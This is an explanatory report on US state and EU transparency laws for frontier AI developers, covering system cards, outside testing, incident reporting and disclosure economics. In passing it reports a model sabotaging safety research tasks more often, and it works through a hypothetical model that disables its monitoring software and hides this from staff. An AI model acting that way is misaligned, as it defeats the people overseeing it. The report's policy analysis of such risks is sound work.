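# What transparency mandates for frontier AI developers add to system cards and outside testing

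## What developers publish, what outsiders test, and what a mandate could change

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A transparency mandate is a law that requires them to disclose specified information about those models to the public or a government body, and penalizes them if they don't. California's SB 53 (2025) is one such law, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Developers already disclose a good deal without being legally required to, and several let outside groups test a model before its release. The value of a mandate depends on what it adds to these voluntary practices.

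### What developers publish

A "frontier" AI system can be defined by its performance or by the computing power used to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators tend to use computing power because they want a threshold that a company can apply before it starts training. California sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations over the whole of a model's training, and reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

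A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, test results and safeguards. Some companies use the older term "model card". Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers the model's honesty, its safeguards against misuse, its behaviour as an autonomous agent, its capacity for sabotage, and whether it can tell when it is being tested. These documents have grown long. The card for two later Anthropic models runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

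A safety framework is a standing document that applies to all of a developer's frontier models. It sets out which dangers the developer tests for, what results count as dangerous, and what the developer will do in response. The system card reports how a particular model fared under the framework. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Claude Fable 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher, and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The company chose the tests, thresholds and safeguards and made the judgment itself, and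 readers of the card see only as much of its reasoning as it discloses.

### What outsiders test

Outside testing means evaluation of a model by people who do not work for its developer. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent testers from contractors hired by the developer. Independent testers are far more numerous and more varied, and they have no commercial tie to the company whose model they test.

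Most of them work with the same product as any customer. A small group gets in earlier or deeper. Brundage and colleagues list the private organisations METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, along with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also grade the access that testers can have:

- Black-box access lets a tester send the model inputs and read its outputs.
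- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning.
- White-box access opens up the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model: training data, source code, internal documents, and versions without the usual safeguards.

Even the few privileged outside testers usually get only black-box access. They rarely have more than a few weeks, and often only days, and developers sometimes change the model during the test. Developers often will not commit to keeping the test questions out of training, and training on them could spoil the same test for the next model.

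Developers mostly decide what the public learns from outside testing, through confidential contracts that set the scope of the work, the testers' access and their right to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers in its documents without naming them. When a system card includes no adverse findings from outside testers, readers often cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or the developer left something out.

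Developers do publish unfavorable findings. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic included the UK institute's finding that the model was about seven times as likely as earlier versions to compromise safety research tasks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, objected that the company had placed this and other setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Testing can also lead to fixes, and Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the two government bodies found and developers fixed before release.

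An audit goes further than a test because an independent party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims, and can examine the company's security and decision-making as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that full auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

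### How this became customary

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, and developers took it up unevenly. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), Meta broke down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source but described that of LLaMA 2 only in general terms, and OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. In July 2023 seven companies promised, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly what the systems could and could not do. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that these promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available. Later that year, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment.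 By late April 2024 three of the four had reportedly not given the UK institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The following month sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The text sets no penalty for breaking these commitments.

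### What a law can add

A mandate can depart from this voluntary practice in six respects.

1. Who must report. A voluntary commitment covers the companies that choose to sign it. A law covers every company that meets its definition, including those that would rather stay quiet.
2. What they must report. Developers now choose the contents of their own cards, and NTIA complained that the differences make it hard to compare models, or to distinguish obfuscation from things the developer does not know. A law can fix a list.
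3. When. A system card usually appears when a model goes on sale. A developer may have been using the model inside the company for some time before that, or may never release it at all. This is internal deployment, and a law can require reports on it. A law can also set a deadline after something goes wrong. SB 53 does this for what it terms a critical safety incident, a category that includes a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring.
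4. To whom. The audience may be the public, a government office, or both.
5. With what penalty for falsehood. A company that exaggerates its safeguards in a voluntary card risks its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit under general rules on deceptive claims. A mandate can make the false statement a violation in its own right.
6. With what independent check. A duty to publish does not by itself give anyone the means to verify what a company publishes. California has begun to address this separately: CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills on third-party verification of AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.

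Researchers disagree about who should receive the information developers disclose. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that details of how a company trains its models, and of its upcoming training runs, go only to governments because they are commercially sensitive. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and a trade secret. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards public disclosure because journalists, academics and citizens often notice harms first and governments have limited resources. SB 53 combines public disclosure with confidential reporting to government. Developers post their frameworks and reports on new models online, but send incident reports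 and summaries of the risks of internal deployment to a state office, and these are exempt from California's public records law. Companies can report details confidentially that they would not post online, but outsiders can see neither those details nor what officials did with them.

A further question is whether anyone acts on the information. Kolt and colleagues give reporting three goals: awareness of risks, better safety practice among developers, and enough visibility for governments to respond. Only the first is about information itself. A law could make developers disclose a great deal that nobody had known without changing how any of them behave. It could also improve safety while revealing little, because a company that knows it must publish a test result may fix the problem first and then publish an unremarkable result. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of generating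 evidence for future policies, so some of its effects may take years to appear.

### The baseline

How much a mandate adds depends on what developers would disclose without it. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently and sufficiently.

Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale, using indicators that range from training data and computing power to risk testing. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from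 an excellent one.

Suppose a law required disclosures worth 60 points on this scale. (No law does, and IBM's models are probably too small for SB 53 to cover, so this is only an illustration.) In the first year, the law would add 46 points for xAI and nothing for IBM. Its effect in later years would depend on what each company would have disclosed without it, and voluntary disclosure can shrink. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index. If IBM's voluntary disclosure fell by that much, from 95 points to 58, the law would add two points. It would still add at least 46 points for xAI, unless xAI had chosen to disclose more.

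Such a decline is hard to predict from past scores. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but part of that drop may come from the measurement, since Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and changed the set of companies between the two editions. Part of the drop is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Between the first edition and the second, however, the average had risen from 37 to 58, largely because companies released new information when the researchers asked for it. Disclosure could therefore rise or fall, and any estimate of a mandate's value includes a guess about which will happen. People who disagree about whether a mandate is worth having may be disagreeing about that guess.

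### What kinds of evidence there are

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits. Comparing legal texts with existing practice shows which duties are new on paper, but not whether companies meet them. Economic theory and laboratory experiments can show when someone with bad news will withhold it and what changes when disclosure is mandatory, though in settings much simpler than a company with lawyers and competitors. Systematic readings of published system cards directly measure what developers already disclose, but cannot show what they chose to leave out. Studies of outside testing can show whether testers find problems and whether developers then fix them, at least in the cases that contracts allow anyone to discuss.

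The first mandates have been in force long enough to compare the periods before and after them, but only roughly, because the models and the political attention paid to them changed over the same months. Researchers can also study a single large incident to trace which facts came out, when, and through which channel, though this is evidence from only one case. Disclosure laws in older industries offer the best chance of measuring whether companies changed their behaviour, since some have run for decades and researchers can compare firms that the law covered with firms that it did not. How closely AI developers resemble those firms is a matter of judgement.

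## What the laws require beyond voluntary practice

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only one of the three state laws now in force. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, though the heaviest duties in the Illinois law don't begin until 2028. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Legislators based much of each law on what companies were already doing. Most of the additions concern who receives information, how soon, and what happens to a company that withholds or distorts it.

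### California's SB 53

SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide or one that discriminates against job applicants. Much of an ordinary system card, including most of what it reports about honesty and everyday misuse, therefore remains voluntary.

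California's computing threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, but most of the law applies only to "large" developers, which also have more than $500 million in revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal deployment. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had already promised much of this. The important addition is the requirement to "comply with" the framework, which makes it illegal for a developer to break its own published rules.

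The company still writes those rules and can change them. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risk, and in June the company finds that it has no time for this before a July launch. It can't lawfully skip the test while the framework still includes that promise, but it can remove the promise, launch the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days of the change. Readers would then learn that the company had lowered its standard and its stated reason, which they might never have found out under a purely voluntary framework.

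Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model. The basic items required of all developers are a website, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can comply even if no outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, so a developer that already publishes a full card on launch day mainly loses the option of publishing late or not at all.

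The duties on internal deployment differ more from voluntary practice. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The duty also depends on the company's diligence, because the law requires a summary of "any" assessment but does not specify how often or how thoroughly the company must assess the risk.

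Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of reportable incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
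- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the theft would not count until somebody was hurt, even though it might be the best warning the state would get. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. It is unclear whether OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents of 2026 met the definition. Members of the public can also file reports. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly anonymized, aggregated report on incidents.

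SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The prohibition matters most for disclosures the statute doesn't require, which must still be truthful. This makes voluntary disclosures on these subjects somewhat more credible, but it might also make companies' lawyers want fewer of them.

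Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore learn more about what is missing than they usually would from a voluntary system card. But outsiders have no routine right under the law to read the full version and judge whether the redactions were necessary.

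Information can also get out through employees. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Disclosures to journalists are not protected, and neither are contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Employees outside the covered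 group keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. For the smallest company in the large tier, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. For the biggest it is negligible, although a public lawsuit might hurt the company more, through discovery and damage to its reputation, than the penalty would. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the chapter sets civil penalties only for large developers.

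### What New York and Illinois change

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That version drops the ban and copies most of California's definitions. The two states' framework and transparency-report duties are nearly identical, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. Those words, which California's statute lacks, could matter if a prosecutor challenges a vague framework.

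The main differences appear in the text of the amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026):

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. It can write rules and may add reporting or publication duties, for example on what a developer must disclose after an incident.
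- Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. For a private company the list includes anyone with a stake of 5% or more.
- Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.
- The act has no whistleblower section.

The rulemaking power may turn out to be the most important item on this list, because the office could require new disclosures without new legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

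Illinois also adopted the 72-hour deadline in a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Unlike the other two states, it requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

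As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-deployment summaries and false statements, and to assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. This is far more than the black-box access most outside testers get, although the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict the notes and copies they take. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

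The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted, and officials who ask for access may still get a redacted version. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider to see the whole record. The audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately, but a company whose framework promised only easy tests could still pass.

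Illinois also differs from California in smaller ways. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, which would help researchers compare companies. An earlier, engrossed version of the bill, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, included whistleblower protections close to California's and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failure to commission an audit was among the violations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state filing and whistleblower provisions start in 2027, and the framework and audit provisions start in 2028.

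Lawyers disagree somewhat about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. "National standard" fits the published documents better, since the laws require almost the same contents and anyone can read a framework on a company's website, while "patchwork" fits companies' dealings with officials, since deadlines, regulators and penalties differ among the laws. California's two new laws on AI auditing do not require audits of frontier developers. One starts a process for setting standards and the other bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group.

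### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires more testing and less publication than the American laws. It has no revenue test, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and can restrict its sale, powers that no agency has under the three state laws.

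The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act's binding duties. Signatories agree to send a safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model they place on the market, they also send a model report with the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the company's case that the remaining risks are acceptable. Signatories also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

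The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The five-day deadline covers the theft of model weights even if nobody is injured, a case SB 53 leaves out.

Little of this reaches the public. Unlike the three state laws, the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. But signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore receive a far more detailed account of a model than Californian officials do, while the public in both places reads the same system card.

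### What is new

The table compares the laws' main duties with what leading developers were doing before. Its baseline is the better-behaved companies, so the laws add more for a company that published little.

| Duty | Did leading developers already do it? | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | A fixed list of topics; reasons for any material change |
| Follow the framework | They promised to | A penalty for breaking it |
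| Publish test results at release | Usually, in system cards | A deadline and a minimum content |
| Use outside testers | Often, on the developer's terms | In the states, a statement of how far they took part; in the EU Code, a duty to use them, with exceptions |
| Report risks of internal deployment | Rarely | Regular confidential summaries to state officials |
| Report serious incidents | When they chose to | Deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
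| Be truthful about catastrophic risk | Subject to general law on deception | A specific ban, with an exception for good faith |
| Explain redactions | Rarely | A description and a reason; five years' retention |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Some had internal channels | Legal protection in California and Illinois |
| Submit to an independent audit | A few limited cases | An annual audit in Illinois from 2028 |

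Leading developers had already largely adopted the two duties that produce the most public information, the framework and the report at release. The laws go beyond voluntary practice on internal deployment and incidents, but most of that information goes to officials who must keep it confidential. The Illinois audit is the main exception, because the public will see at least part of the result.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws. It argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a reasonable case for making voluntary practices mandatory before adding anything stricter.

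### An example: three months inside the company

Suppose a large developer begins using a new model internally on February 1, 2028, and releases it worldwide on May 1. By then all the laws described here will apply, assuming nobody amends them. On March 12 the company discovers that, outside any test, the model has been disabling some of the software that monitors it and hiding this from staff. The company concludes that this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Disclosure would then proceed roughly as follows.

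- Before February: The public can read the company's framework, including its general approach to internal deployment. The AI Office probably knows that the model exists, because a developer planning to sell in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold.
- February 1 to March 11: Nobody outside the company has to learn anything more, unless a quarterly summary happens to fall due.
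- March 15: The 72-hour deadline expires in New York and Illinois. New York's office, Illinois's emergency management agency and the Illinois attorney general have each received a short description of the incident.
- March 27: California's 15-day deadline expires, and its Office of Emergency Services has a similar report.
- March 31: If the company files at the end of each quarter, all three states receive a summary of any assessment it has made of the risks of using the model internally. On a schedule that ran from the end of January, the same summary could arrive on April 30, one day before the release.
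- May 1: The public gets the transparency report, probably inside a system card. The AI Office gets the model report, with the fuller evaluation results and the company's argument for releasing the model.
- Later in 2028 or in 2029: The Illinois auditor reports on whether the company followed its framework. The public sees a redacted copy within 30 days of the company receiving the report. The law sets no date by which the auditor must finish.
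- January 2029: The states' annual reports cover the incident in anonymized form, combined with any others.

The public would learn nothing about the model during its three months of internal use. It might not learn on May 1 that the model had evaded monitoring either, because the state laws require a summary of risk assessments at release but not an account of past incidents. The ban on misleading statements would help a little, because the company could not claim that its monitoring had worked throughout. Readers of the annual reports would eventually learn that a model had deceived its developer, but not which model or which developer.

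Even the states would learn of the incident only because the company judged that it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company concluded otherwise, it would not have to file an incident report, and an official who might disagree would need another way to learn of the incident. A protected employee might be the only source. The AI Office's position is less certain, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it is unclear how far that exclusion covers a model in everyday internal use.

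### What the laws leave open

None of the state laws requires a particular test or a minimum score. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Two companies could release equally capable models and both comply, even if biologists tested one model for months and the other only answered multiple-choice questions for an afternoon. The disclosures would show readers the difference if the summaries were detailed enough.

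The AI Act does require evaluation, so the second company would be out of compliance in Europe. But the Act doesn't list approved tests either, and under the Code a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories agree not to go ahead with a model that fails those criteria, and the AI Office can challenge criteria it considers too lax.

Penalizing a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A commitment to "halt deployment if a model scores above 60% on this test" is easy to enforce, so a company may prefer to say it "will consider appropriate mitigations," which is almost impossible to break. New York's requirement for detail and public criticism of companies that weaken published commitments both discourage this. The frameworks that companies have revised since January 2026 are the first evidence of whether those pressures outweigh the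 incentive to promise less.

### The federal arrangement

In a June 2026 executive order, the US government instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers give it access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that the government has created one in practice. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

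Federal officials may thus learn about a model weeks before the public does, both from the model itself and from the developer's summary, and they have shown that they can delay or reverse a release. State officials receive documents and can sue over a missing or false one, but these laws don't let them stop a release. The public gets much less from the federal arrangement than from the state laws. In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tests for or what result would lead it to object, and a company that declines to take part breaks no published rule.

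## Theory and laboratory experiments on voluntary and compelled disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have asked whether sellers need a law to make them reveal what they know about their products. The classic answer is that a ban on lying is enough. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. A seller who gives no number must have an empty box. Sellers foresee this reasoning, so they state the true number. Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) derives the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and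 a buyer who treats any omission with "extreme skepticism".

The argument carries over to AI developers. Suppose five developers are numbered by their risk scores, from 1 (safest) to 5. Each knows its own score and suffers a penalty equal to the score outsiders believe it has, perhaps through lost customers or attention from regulators. Outsiders know that the five scores are 1 to 5, and assign a silent developer the average score of the silent group. Publishing is free.

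1. If everyone is silent, outsiders assume a score of 3 for each developer. Developers 1 and 2 can improve on that by publishing.
2. Developers 3, 4 and 5 are still silent, and their average is 4. Developer 3 publishes.
3. The average of the remaining two is 4.5, so Developer 4 publishes.
4. Only Developer 5 is silent, and everyone can work out its score.

A mandate would make Developer 5 publish a number that everybody already knew. Grossman asked what a disclosure law adds to a law against lying, and under these conditions it adds nothing. If frontier AI met the same conditions, California could have enacted only SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, without the required reports.

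Grossman assumed that a statement costs nothing to communicate or to check. His contrasting example was a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research a patient might need four years of medical training to understand. The doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify it. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is closer to the doctor's case than to the one Grossman assumed.

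### When publishing is costly

Now suppose that publishing adds a burden of 1.2 on the same scale. Developer 1 still publishes, because its total burden of 2.2 is less than the 3 it would bear by staying silent. The average among the silent developers rises to 3.5, so Developer 2 publishes at a total of 3.2. The remaining three average 4. Developer 3 would bear 4.2 if it published, so it stays silent, and so do Developers 4 and 5. A mandate would add disclosures from these three developers.

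Outsiders already knew that these three developers averaged 4. A mandate would show them each developer's score, which could change what developers do. Suppose Developer 5 can cut its score to 4 by spending 0.5 on safeguards. Without a mandate it gains nothing, since outsiders can't see the improvement and assume a score of 4 anyway. With a mandate it saves 1 by spending 0.5. But the mandate also makes the three developers pay a total of 3.6 to publish.

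Robert Verrecchia built the standard model of costly disclosure in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes the model as showing that the more disclosure costs, the better the news must be before a firm will publish it. Verrecchia later found that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Many safety evaluations give only a rough idea of what a model could do in the world, so developers lose less by withholding the results.

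A small cost does not stop unravelling. At a cost of 0.4, Developer 4 would still publish, since its total of 4.4 is below 4.5. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows more generally that costs prevent full disclosure only when they are large enough to offset its benefits, and that more than one outcome can be stable. The example with a cost of 1.2 has a second stable outcome, in which Developer 3 also publishes because its total of 4.2 is below the silent average of 4.5. A mandate would add only two disclosures in that case. The two outcomes differ only because outsiders expect different things of a silent company, so a custom like publishing system cards could weaken even if publishing became no more expensive.

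For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the expense of writing a report is minor. The larger risks are probably that competitors will learn from it and that lawyers might use it against the company. A mandate doesn't remove those risks, although the right to redact trade secrets limits what competitors can learn.

### When outsiders can't tell what a company knows

Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that a developer has a result to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if outsiders don't know this, a firm with bad news can stay silent, because they can't tell it from a firm with no news.

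Suppose ten developers have risk scores from 1 to 5, with two at each score and 5 the riskiest. One of each pair has tested its model, but outsiders can't tell which. The tested developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 publish. The silent group contains the tested 4 and 5 and the five untested developers, so its average score is 24 ÷ 7, or about 3.4. A tested developer with a score of 4 is better off in that group. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe such firms as riding "on the coattails" of those that do not know their own risk. The untested developers are worse off, because they average 3 but outsiders treat them as a 3.4.

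A mandate would expose the tested 4 and 5 if the state could find out who had tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume it can, at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. They also assume a private auditor can't certify that a firm has no test results.

Frontier AI fits this model only partly. Outsiders know from the safety frameworks that the leading developers test for biological and cyber risks, so they would notice if a system card had no results on either. They have no similar way to know about an extra test that went badly or an incident during internal use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, argues that no amount of encouragement is likely to make developers share near-misses that could hurt their reputations, so some mandated disclosure is probably necessary. On this reasoning, mandates should bring out more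 new information about incidents and internal deployment than about standard tests.

Even when a company publishes a long report, readers may not know whether it is complete. Milgrom's main result requires that the buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of findings. In that case, the seller reports the most favorable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the missing findings are no better than the weakest one reported, but doesn't learn how bad they are. A developer that runs 40 tests could likewise feature only the ten most favorable results in its summary.

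Outside evaluators who work inside the company could reduce this problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer can correct factual errors and request redactions of sensitive material, but the evaluators keep editorial control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which a developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

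### When readers don't assume the worst

Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a game much like the five-developer example, except that high numbers were good. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should show it.

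Senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about the withheld numbers and guessed too high. The researchers also asked participants what they believed, and found that senders' decisions to withhold closely followed what they expected receivers to guess. Those expectations were accurate on average, so the withholding looks like a sensible response to trusting receivers. A sender with a 2 should show it if receivers treat silence as a 1, but earns more by hiding it if they guess 2.5.

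The game was much simpler than a system card, and professional evaluators probably read documents more skeptically than the participants did. But Jin and colleagues found that participants lacked skepticism when they didn't get repeated feedback, and readers of system cards also get little feedback. If they assume that an unreported test went well, they may never learn that it went badly.

A few trusting readers can also reduce what everyone learns. In the model of *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a small fraction of consumers always buy as if the product were very safe. These consumers raise profits for both safer and less safe firms and weaken the incentive to disclose voluntarily. Expert readers of system cards therefore can't be relied on to produce full disclosure for everyone else. A mandate helps trusting readers because they can understand a published bad result more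 easily than they can notice a missing one.

### Whether a duty to disclose reduces testing

So far the developers have already had their results. A developer that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look.

Suppose a model is worth 10 to its developer if tests show it is safe and 2 if they show it is dangerous. An untested model, or one whose developer stays silent, is worth 6. The model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the test costs 1.

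| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | | 6 |
| Test, with voluntary disclosure | ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 − 1 | 7 |
| Test, with compelled disclosure | ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 − 1 | 5 |

When disclosure is voluntary, the developer tests, publishes good results and hides bad ones. It doesn't test if disclosure is compelled, so nobody, including the developer, learns what tests would have shown.

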